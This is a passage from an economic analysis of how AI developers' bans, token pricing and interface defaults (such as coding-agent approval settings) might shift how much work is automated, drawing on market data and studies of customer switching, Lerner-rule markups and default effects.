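Nobody has measured these ratios directly for AI models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for indirect evidence in how use of existing models changed when a new one appeared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter dropped at once. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues later described the drop as nearly one-for-one with the rise of the new model. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell little or not at all. Claude 4 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in much the same way, although a good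 deal of use stayed with the older model.

Anthropic's customers had good reasons to stay with its models. Many were programmers who wanted the strongest coding model and had already settled on Sonnet. The new versions cost about the same as the old ones, and moving to a new version takes less work than adapting software to another company's model. Fradkin adds that the brand may have attracted some users, or coding tools may have worked especially well with Claude.

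The small number of people who moved between developers does not show that d is low. A customer's upgrade from one Sonnet to the next shows that the two models are close substitutes. If Anthropic blocked a use on all its models, the customer could not switch to another Sonnet and would have to make a choice that the release data never show. Suppose that Anthropic withdrew one Sonnet model and that, of 100 units of use, 70 moved to another Sonnet, 24 moved to rivals and 6 ended. If Anthropic then withdrew the other Sonnet, and those 70 units split between moving to rivals and ending in the same ratio of 24 to 6, another 56 units would move to rivals, bringing their total to 80 percent of the original use.

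The Sonnet releases support two narrower conclusions. First, a developer that restricts one model but leaves a similar one unrestricted will mostly shift use between its own models. Second, rival models were imperfect substitutes for Sonnet in early 2025, because otherwise a clearly better Sonnet would have taken use from them too. In Ritz's model of leakage, imperfect substitution corresponds to a value of g below 1.

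Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model released the same month, did not visibly reduce the use of competing models and seems to have added new use. If Google had withdrawn it a week later, some of that use might have stopped instead of moving to another model. A year later, customers could have switched to many other fast, cheap models. A model may therefore be hard to replace only for a short time.

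These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a release, and they are reliable only if nothing else changed demand in that period. A large app that joined OpenRouter in the same week as the release could distort them, and they would miss customers who took two months to switch from a rival.

### Price sensitivity is a different quantity

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues also estimate how strongly customers respond to price. Several companies may host the same open-source model at different prices, so the economists compared hosts of an identical model on the same day and tracked what happened when one changed its price. They estimate an elasticity of −1.11, which means a host processes about 10 percent fewer tokens if it raises its price by 10 percent.

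This figure cannot be used for d. An elasticity measures how much use a developer loses after a price rise, while a diversion ratio measures the share of that lost use that goes to rivals. If a developer lost 10 percent of its use, the elasticity would be the same whether those customers all chose a rival (d = 1) or all gave the work back to their staff (d = 0). This estimate is also about hosts, so the customers who moved may well have kept using the same model.

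Diversion could be higher after a ban than after a small price rise. A small price rise drives away the customers who valued the product least, while a ban also removes customers who would have paid much more and will look harder for a substitute.

The estimate shows only a modest response to day-to-day price changes, even though the hosts offered identical models and customers could have moved to the cheapest. Some of that response may have come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically, partly by price, rather than from customers. Many users evidently do not reconsider their supplier every day, although a ban would force them to.

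### Do businesses switch suppliers or add them?

A business that already pays two developers can move blocked work without finding a new supplier. Such businesses have become common. *Anthropic's breakout month*, published by Ramp, reports that 16 percent of Ramp's business customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. About 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. By May, 52 percent of the businesses that used either company used both.

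Ramp concluded in January that Anthropic was growing because OpenAI's customers were adding a second supplier. About 4 percent of business customers cancelled each month at both companies, and Ramp reasoned that OpenAI's rate would have been higher if its customers had been leaving for Anthropic. Yet in May it reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. These findings are hard to reconcile unless behaviour changed quickly or "switched" includes firms that moved most of their work but kept an old subscription, a change that cancellation figures don't capture. Even so, losing 4 percent a month is substantial, since nearly 40 percent of customers would leave within a year if the rate applied equally to all of them.

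Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that Azure's customers tend to settle on a favourite model. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of the firms with several models still sent over 90 percent of their use to one of them. The economists interpret this as a sign that the firms were experimenting. The data give little indication of how easily firms would change developers, because these firms mostly used OpenAI's models, and a customer with two models often had two from OpenAI.

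Programming tools are a clearer case of easy switching. Fradkin found that users of Cline and Roo Code, two coding apps, divided their use between models from several developers in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular in both apps, with Gemini 2.5 Pro second. These are totals across all users, so they do not prove that any one programmer used both models. But the apps were already connected to all these models, so a programmer who lost access to one could pick another from a menu.

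A firm's preference for one supplier also matters less when a developer restricts a single use. The firm can keep using Claude for programming and send only the blocked task to OpenAI, so d for that task could be high even if hardly any customers cancelled.

### What happened when access ended

In the best-studied interruption, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. If Italian programmers had depended on ChatGPT and found no replacement, their output should have fallen relative to that of programmers in the other three countries.

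Italian programmers' output did not fall significantly overall when Italy banned ChatGPT, but they closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or other work to be done. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting them or giving them faulty code that they could not easily correct.

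*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reported a more dramatic result. In a sample of about 8,000 users, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version and deserves more weight.

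Many Italians got around the block on ChatGPT. Within days, there was a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AtlasVPN, a VPN seller, estimated that VPN traffic from Italy had risen by 400 percent, according to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, but at the time Google offered Bard only to users in the United States and Britain.

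Stable output could mean that programmers quickly found another way to use AI, which would imply a high d. It could also mean that they did the work themselves and ChatGPT had not been saving them much time, which would imply a low d. The study has no data on which tools people used, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was also far less useful for programming than today's agents, so programmers lost less by going without it.

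Competitors have responded quickly when AI developers restricted Chinese customers. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China, where it had never officially offered its API, that it would block their access from July 9. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were offering them free tokens or help moving their software. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through Azure, so some customers could keep the same model. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries, wherever they operated. Zhipu promptly offered to move Claude users to its own model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on where the customers went. China had several strong domestic suppliers that wanted the business, so switching may have been easier there than it would be for a more specialised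 use.

In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, Anthropic also withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Users could therefore switch to a rival model almost immediately, but they could also return to Claude by another route. Use that returns to the same developer isn't part of d, because the restriction hasn't blocked it. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access in July, after another company, Cognition, agreed to buy it.

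By May 2026, Anthropic had also stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools. Ramp mentions this among the billing changes that have turned customers against one developer or the other. But customers could still use Claude in those tools if they paid by the token, so the change was more like a price increase than a ban. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic kept rising, from 34.4 percent in April to 44.8 percent in October. That share does not measure how many individual programmers moved their work to another model.

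### A range for the diverted share

None of these cases gives a measured value of d. To estimate it, a researcher would need to track the same customers across all their suppliers before and after a restriction, and know which work they gave back to people. Ramp's token records could show how some American firms moved between suppliers, but not which work they gave back to people.

A rough estimate of d is still defensible for programmers whose tools already offer several developers' models. If rivals allow the blocked use and their models do it nearly as well, d is probably between 0.8 and 1 within a month. These programmers can change models in minutes, and the savings from coding agents give them a strong reason to switch. The lower end allows for some who find the second-best model not worth its cost or the time needed to check its work.

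For businesses that already pay two developers, a range of 0.6 to 0.95 after several months seems reasonable. They have a contract with the second developer, but adapting their software and getting security approval could keep the figure much lower in the first weeks. This range is a judgement based on how these firms buy AI, because no study has observed them after a restriction.

The evidence does not narrow d to a useful range for businesses with a single supplier or for consumers, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. A small firm that pays $16 per employee per month might sign up with a rival the same afternoon, or might decide the task isn't worth the trouble. Firms that have built complex software around one model could take many months to move, and those working with medical or financial records may have few approved alternatives.

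The remaining uncertainty about d matters even where d is high. If a developer with 60 percent of a use blocks a tenth of its business, total use falls by 1.2 percent when d is 0.8 and by 0.3 percent when d is 0.95, assuming no rival copies the restriction.

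## Pricing AI that replaces labour

A developer that wants less of some kind of automation can charge more for it instead of banning it. At a higher price, customers can still automate the tasks where AI saves them the most, but they have a reason to keep people on the rest. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Price of Intelligence*, work out what a developer should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. They conclude that it should usually charge less than a profit-maximising firm would, which would lead to more automation. Restrepo discloses on the title page that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. A developer may well welcome advice to sell more AI, although following it would reduce its profit somewhat.

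### The modified Lerner rule

Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics, gives the price at which a firm with market power earns the most:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

Here P is the price, MC is the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 3, the margin is a third of the price, so something that costs 50 to supply sells for 75. A customer who would have paid 60 does not buy it, even though supplying them would have cost the firm only 50.

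Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a factor M that reflects the firm's aims:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

A firm with M equal to 0 sells at cost, and one with M above 1 charges more than a profit maximiser would. For an AI that does the work of a single occupation, their formula for M can be written compactly as

M = 1 − μ + (μ·g + κ)·L/q,

where q is the amount of the work that AI does and L is the amount that people still do.

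The 1 stands for profit. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, is how much the firm values gains to everyone else. Subtracting μ accounts for efficiency because it moves the price towards cost, so fewer customers go without something they value above its cost.

The distribution term, μ·g, depends on the incomes of the people who do the work now. If these workers are poorer than average, g is positive and the firm charges more to protect their wages. If they are rich, g is negative and the firm charges less, because cheaper AI moves income from well-paid workers to everyone who buys what they produce.

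The last weight, κ, stands for labour-market stability. The firm counts each worker's loss as a percentage of earnings before AI, so a $10,000 loss counts more for a low earner. It ignores what the worker saves through cheaper goods. Lehr and Restrepo justify this partly by arguing that people notice a pay cut more than a fall in prices, and partly by pointing to a firm's interest in avoiding public discontent.

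### Markups in 525 occupations

To quantify the rule, Lehr and Restrepo imagine an AI for each of 525 US occupations that can do the job at half the current cost of labour, including any remaining cost of integration and checking. They assume that one firm sells it, that people leave the occupation for other work at a rate of 4 percent a year, and that the elasticity of demand for the occupation's work is 3. Buyers cannot tell the AI's work from a person's, so anyone still in the occupation earns what buyers pay for the AI's work.

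Markups below are percentages of cost, not of price. The third column applies them to work that cost 100 before AI and now costs the developer 50 to do with AI. The planner is a hypothetical authority that sets the supply of AI for society's benefit, cares equally about welfare and stability, and has no other policy available.

| Who sets the price | Initial markup | Initial price and wage (old wage = 100) | Long-run markup |
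|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that values only profit | about 32% | 66 | 50% |
| Firm that values profit and efficiency | about 15% | 57.5 | 20% |
| Firm with all four aims, low-paid work | 33% | 66.5 | 20% |
| Firm with all four aims, high-paid work | 15% | 57.5 | 20% |
| Planner, low-paid work | 7% | 53.5 | none |
| Planner, high-paid work | under 1% | about 50 | none |

A developer that maximises profit initially sets its markup over cost below the 50 percent that Lerner's rule gives for an elasticity of 3, because people still compete with its AI. As they leave the occupation, that competition weakens and the developer raises its markup.

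The socially minded firms in the table will give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the whole economy. Those that care about stability will also give up $1 of profit to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2. For low-paid work, the effects of the stability and efficiency aims on the price almost cancel out, and a firm with all four aims charges nearly the same as one that cares only about profit.

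Concern for how income is distributed hardly changes the markup on AI that replaces labour. Distributional weights inferred from how progressive US taxes are add 0.1 percentage points to the markup on AI that replaces the lowest-paid work and take about 1 point off the markup on AI that replaces the highest-paid work. The increase for the lowest-paid work is small because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average cashier's household, for example, is at the 42nd percentile of income. Even weights ten times as strong would add only about 1 point to the markup for the lowest-paid work.

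If AI were sold at cost, Lehr and Restrepo's model would justify taxes equal to the planner's markups. A monopolist charges a far higher markup for its own benefit, so Lehr and Restrepo oppose taxing AI whose developers already have a lot of market power. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax because in their model layoffs reduce spending on other firms' products, a loss that Lehr and Restrepo leave out.

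The results also depend on using an elasticity of 3. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate of 2.1 for broad occupations. With that value, a profit maximiser's markup would start at about 36 percent and rise to 91 percent, eventually bringing the price of the AI's work close to the old wage.

### Why stability drops out of the price

In the formula for M, the ratio L/q multiplies both distribution and stability. L falls as people move to other jobs. If it falls by 4 percent a year, half of the original labour remains after about 17 years. A firm that cares about stability therefore sets its highest price relative to a profit maximiser's at the start, when many people still depend on the occupation, and lowers that relative price as they leave.

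Cheaper AI reduces the ratio by increasing q. Selling 1 percent more AI brings profit and efficiency gains in proportion to the amount already in use, but lowers the occupation's wage by at most a third of 1 percent, whatever that amount is. When Lehr and Restrepo reduce the AI's cost from 50 to 20 percent of labour's, the quantity sold rises about tenfold, and a stability-minded firm charges almost the same price as a profit-maximising one.

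Workers can still be worse off. With a profit-maximising firm, the model gives an initial wage loss of about 34 percent when AI costs half as much as labour, and about 70 percent when it costs a fifth as much. Stability stops affecting the price because a higher price would then protect little income and greatly reduce output. Workers would need help from elsewhere, and Lehr and Restrepo find that a more redistributive tax system gives the developer less reason to consider workers' losses when it sets its price.

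The timetable is less certain than the formula, because in the model people leave at the same rate however quickly AI arrives. If only 1 percent left each year, it would take 69 years for half of them to leave.

### One such developer among profit maximisers

Most of these results assume a monopoly, and the AI market has several large developers. In an extension, Lehr and Restrepo let n identical firms compete by choosing quantities, as in the Cournot model. The rule becomes

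(P − MC)/P = [(1 − μ)/n + (μ·g + κ)·L/q]/ε,

where q is now the AI work of all n firms together. Competition divides the profit and efficiency part by n but leaves distribution and stability whole. Lehr and Restrepo infer that in a competitive market, where prices are already near cost, protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the profit-maximising price.

But that holds because all n firms share the same social aims. Suppose instead that one firm cares about profit and stability and the other n − 1 care only about profit. Lehr and Restrepo's proof contains the condition for a single firm, and adding up the conditions for all n gives

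(P − MC)/P = (1 + κ·L/q)/(n·ε).

Competition now divides the stability part by n as well, much as a single firm's cut shrinks to 1/n in the linear Cournot model.

With four developers, an AI that costs half as much as labour and workers on average earnings, the model gives these initial prices, again with the old wage at 100:

- 53.8 if all four care only about profit
- 54.2 if one of them also cares about stability
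- 55.4 if all four do.

The lone stability-minded developer sells 30 percent less than it would as a profit maximiser and earns 23 percent less profit. Each rival earns 17 percent more, and wages in the occupation rise by 0.7 percent. Rivals offset about two thirds of the developer's cut in output, compared with three quarters if the demand curve were a straight line. They would offset all of it if products were identical, firms competed on price and rivals had spare capacity.

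In the same calculation, a developer that cares about efficiency and sets μ at one half, as in the table, sells twice as much as each of its three rivals. The price falls to 53.0, as if a fifth profit-maximising firm had entered. This change is also small, because competition has already brought the price close to cost. Lehr and Restrepo's advice to charge less matters most for a developer whose model nobody else can yet match, since that developer still has a large margin to give up.

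### Token prices in 2026

Actual prices have fallen fast. Kharazian reports in Ramp's November data that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that by late October Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic was already 48 percent below its February peak of $1.22. A separate index from Silicon Data had fallen 54 percent since May.

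Both developers cut their prices several times that summer and autumn. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives a timeline that includes these changes:

| Date | Developer | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna: input from $1 to $0.20, output from $6 to $1.20 |
| August 21 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: input from $5 to $4, output from $30 to $20, for three months |
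| September 1 | Anthropic | Fable 5.1: stored text from $1 (Fable 5) to $0.25 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol: input $2, output $10, half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Opus 5.5: input $4, output $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 |

Stored text matters because a coding agent rereads the earlier conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that this rereading accounts for nearly all of an agent's token costs, and that the September 1 change alone made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use. *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Google also lowered the monthly price of its basic consumer AI plan in June, from $7.99 to $4.99.

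The average price can also fall when no developer changes a price. If half of all tokens cost $2 and half cost $0.50, the average is $1.25. If the cheap model's share rises to 70 percent, the average drops 24 percent to $0.95. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) found that 83 percent of the 374 paid models on that marketplace kept the same price all month, and that price rises were almost as common as cuts. Longer agent sessions also lower the average because they use more stored text, which is cheap.

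We can infer little about a developer's aims from a price cut unless we also know its costs, because under Lerner's rule a profit maximiser passes on savings too. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July cuts to years of efficiency gains and presents cheap AI as part of the company's mission. OpenAI says its Sol model had recently helped cut serving costs by 20 percent and raise token-generation efficiency by over 15 percent. If these gains were separate and applied equally to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30 percent, so most of the 80 percent cut in Luna's price must have come from earlier improvements or a thinner margin.

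Competition probably explains some of it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas OpenAI made this one after three weeks. Without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to an OpenAI chart that Woolf reproduces. Renting AI chips also became more expensive during 2026, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), so developers' savings didn't come from cheaper hardware.

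### Can one developer hold a price up?

Anthropic has charged more than its main rival for months. In September, its customers on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens, compared with 48 cents at OpenAI (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Anthropic's average had not fallen much below 90 cents since June. It also earned more revenue than any competitor in July (TechRadar, *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*), so many customers evidently thought its models were worth the extra money.

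The price gap overstates how much more expensive Anthropic is, because models differ in how much work they do per token. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Anthropic's $200 monthly plan bought about five times as much use, valued at list prices, as OpenAI's.

Despite the premium, Anthropic's average price fell 22 percent between the start of August and early September. Parekh also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's discounts had drawn business away from Anthropic at companies including Replit and Rippling. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending between suppliers from one month to the next.

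A developer can therefore keep the price of its own product high as long as customers consider it better, but it has much less power over the price of automation. A firm that switches from tokens at 90 cents to tokens at 48 cents can buy 88 percent more with the same budget. If the cheaper model does the work about as well, the firm may automate more than before.

### Why a price cut spreads further

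A developer can lower prices across the market by cutting its own, because rivals have to match the cut or risk losing customers. To have this effect, the developer needs enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. It can't raise prices across the market in the same way, because rivals can leave theirs unchanged and gain customers.

Woolf sees a clear exchange of price cuts between OpenAI and Anthropic and thinks it reasonable to assume that each was reacting to the other. The timing only partly supports this. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies released their cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. That is too close together for either release to have been a response to the other. Both companies had found ways to serve models more cheaply, and both faced low-priced open-weight competitors. If OpenAI had held back a cut, Anthropic or a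 Chinese developer might have offered something similar a few weeks later. One developer's cut may therefore make cheap AI available sooner without changing how cheap it eventually becomes.

The amount of automation a price cut adds is also uncertain. Businesses' token spending on Ramp was flat in August and September while their use rose, and spending barely grew in October. With prices down 21 percent, flat spending means about 27 percent more tokens. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so the effect of lower prices was probably smaller. Woolf also cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, showing that total spending rose even though the cost per token more than halved after April.

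With Lehr and Restrepo's elasticity of 3, a 21 percent fall in the price of automated work would roughly double the amount customers buy. One month is too short to test that figure, and tokens are only part of the cost of automation. If tokens make up 30 percent of the cost, and integration and human review make up the rest, a 21 percent fall in token prices lowers the total by about 6 percent. Use would then grow by only about 22 percent, even with an elasticity of 3.

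Price cuts should have the most effect on routine, high-volume work where checking each result costs little. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, expects Luna's price to push extraction and summarisation towards the cheapest models, and OpenAI mentions classifying customer calls and messages. Some of this work is low-paid, and Lehr and Restrepo's firm with all four aims would charge the highest markup for it. A developer that sells general-purpose tokens can't vary its markup this way, because the price is the same whether the customer replaces a clerk or an economist. It would need separate products for particular jobs, such as a customer-service agent priced per case, but customers could still build a cheaper version from another developer's tokens.

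## Default settings and interface design

A developer that wants people to stay involved in their work might lose fewer customers by changing a default setting than by raising prices. Customers who dislike the default can change it without switching suppliers, whereas a price rise affects every customer and leads some to leave.

People keep default settings because changing them takes effort, because they read the default as advice, and because many never notice they had a choice. The best-known measurements come from retirement saving. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its savings plan automatically while letting them opt out. Participation among new employees rose by about 48 percentage points. Many of them also kept the default contribution of 3 percent of pay and the default fund,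 a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

A saver can forget a default pension contribution for years, but a coding agent that asks for permission before each step interrupts the programmer dozens of times a day, and each interruption reminds them of the setting. A default that lets the agent continue without asking is easier to forget. Inattention therefore probably does more to preserve defaults that speed up automation than defaults that slow it down.

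### Two tutors built on GPT-4

Researchers have rarely assigned people at random to different designs of the same model. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did so in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, in a study published as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions covering around 15 percent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT at the time. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

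KQED reports that students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent worse than the students who had practised on their own, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

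Because the students did not choose their program, its design must explain most of the difference. But the teachers' input may have made GPT Tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of withholding them. It also measured learning, not the share of work that AI did. Students could not switch programs during the sessions, whereas a student at home who wanted the answer could have opened ChatGPT.

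GPT-4 is now an old model, but later research also suggests that people tend to hand over a whole task when the product lets them. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish experiment, has since run another with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work "with very minimal interaction".

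### Cursor's switch to an agent

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that runs on several developers' models. Its maker added an agent in November 2024 and made it the default mode in February 2025, according to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*. From then on, a programmer who asked for a change got an agent that could search files and run commands, unless they chose a simpler mode.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared output at 24 organisations that had Cursor with output at eight that did not, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* After Cursor's agent became the default, the number of code changes that the Cursor group merged into its programs each week rose by 39 percent relative to the other group. The rate at which programmers reversed merged changes did not differ significantly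 over the next six months.

LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) presents the 39 percent gain as the effect of making the agent the default. But the study had no comparison group of users who had access to the agent but had to turn it on themselves. The estimate therefore includes everything that improved for Cursor's users over the period, such as the agent itself, their experience with it and the available models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came out in the same month as the new default. The comparison group also had only eight organisations, so a big project at one or two of them could have shifted the result.

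If those other changes raised output, the default alone added less than 39 percent, and perhaps much less. To measure the default's effect, Cursor's maker would need to offer the agent to all users and make it the default for a randomly chosen half of them.

An increase in merged code also does not mean an equal increase in software that reaches users, as Demirer and colleagues found when they compared commits with releases. Some costs may appear only later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, who found short-term gains in speed but also more technical debt (shortcuts that make a program harder to change). Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, wrote that there is no definitive metric yet for AI's economic impact on software engineering.

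Cursor's coding agent suited different people than earlier autocomplete tools did. Less experienced workers are more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, but with the agent, an extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6 percent higher acceptance rate. Experienced programmers also more often asked for a plan before any code. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 percent more often than engineers did, although they may have asked for simpler things. An agent interface works best for people who can describe a whole task and judge the result, so making it the default could change how work is automated even if the amount of automation stayed the same.

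### Automation in the chat app and through the API

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares use across the company's products by having Claude classify samples of conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as "translate this document", and then gives little further input or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work.

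In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50 percent of uses of Claude.ai, its chat product. In November 2025, automation made up 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations and augmentation 52 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic found that automation still dominated API traffic.

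The next edition, *Learning curves* by Anthropic (2026), covers a week in February 2026. Augmentation rose slightly to 53 percent on Claude.ai, and automation fell sharply in the API data. PPC Land attributes that fall to a change in how workflows are classified. If so, the size of the gap between the two products depends partly on the classification method.

The gap could come from differences in the jobs people use each product for, even if product design has no effect. Suppose that people automate routine jobs 90 percent of the time and open-ended jobs 30 percent of the time, whichever product they use. If routine jobs make up 78 percent of API use and 33 percent of chat use, automation will account for 77 percent of API use and 50 percent of chat use, almost exactly the figures from September 2025. These proportions are invented, but it is plausible that people use the API more for routine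 jobs. A firm with 10,000 invoices to classify, for example, would choose the API to avoid handling each one in a chat.

The June 2026 edition of the Index has a more informative comparison of Claude Code with chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Anthropic (2026) scored how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of the difference arose because people produce different things with Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more of the same tasks.

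People made similar requests for blog posts and articles in chat, Cowork and Claude Code, but the working methods differed. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic's Opus models run 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations, and people may trust a stronger model with more. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a difference of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model.

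That is better evidence of a design effect than the split between chat and API, but people still chose which product to open. Someone who writes a blog post in a programmer's tool may already have notes and templates on their computer, and may have intended to hand over the whole job. People also differ in how much they like to delegate. In a linked survey of about 9,700 Claude users, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Women also used Claude Code less, so the survey data cannot fully separate the effect of the user from the effect of the product.

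The 0.37 points are about 9 percent of the scale's range. The true effect of design could be smaller, because Claude Code attracts people who want to delegate. It could also be larger for a product designed to keep people involved, since Anthropic's chat app was not designed for that.

### Who escapes a default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions.

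Part of this rise may have occurred because the most experienced users wanted more autonomy from the start. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. The default may also have a strong effect, since even these heavy users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between human messages), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A default that requires approval for every step therefore mostly affects beginners, and it keeps them supervising in a way that many would later abandon.

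In businesses, an administrator may choose the setting for everyone. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, settings managed by an organisation stayed as they were, according to Anthropic's release notes, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). Administrators at Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, turned on the more autonomous mode for all 550 employees. Another firm could use the same controls to forbid it. The companies that spend most on AI probably have staff who manage these settings, so a developer's default may have the least influence over the customers who use AI most.

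API customers bypass the developer's interface and write their own software, which determines when a person has to approve something. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models to Cursor, but Cursor's maker decided to put its agent first. Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions that agents take through its API. The figure is 87 percent for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for the most complex tasks. Claude made these estimates from isolated actions, and Anthropic cannot see whether someone reviews the work later in the customer's system.

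A developer can somewhat influence API use through the habits it trains into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, Claude does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason it stops is to offer a choice between approaches. API customers get a model with the same training, but they can tell it not to ask questions, or they can build a system where nobody is there to answer them.

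The effect of a slower default on total automation is therefore roughly

s·r·k·z·(1 − d),

where s is the developer's share of all automated use and r is the fraction of its use that passes through interfaces whose defaults it controls. People keep the default in a fraction k of that use and take back a fraction z of the work. As before, d is the fraction that moves to other suppliers.

Suppose s is 40 percent, r is one half, k is 60 percent and z is a tenth. The default then returns 1.2 percent of all automated work to people, before counting customers who leave. If d is only 0.2, because most users who object change the setting and stay, about 1 percent remains, slightly more than the 0.8 percent left when the same developer banned a tenth of its use and 80 percent of that tenth moved elsewhere. If people keep the default in only a quarter of the use, 0.4 percent remains.

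These numbers are illustrative, and z is the most doubtful. Approval prompts take more human time, but the agent still writes the code. They might lower automation only by making a few tasks too tedious to delegate, in which case z would be close to zero. A tutor that makes the student solve the problem has a much higher z, but its users also have more reason to switch to another product.

### Anthropic's retreat from manual approval

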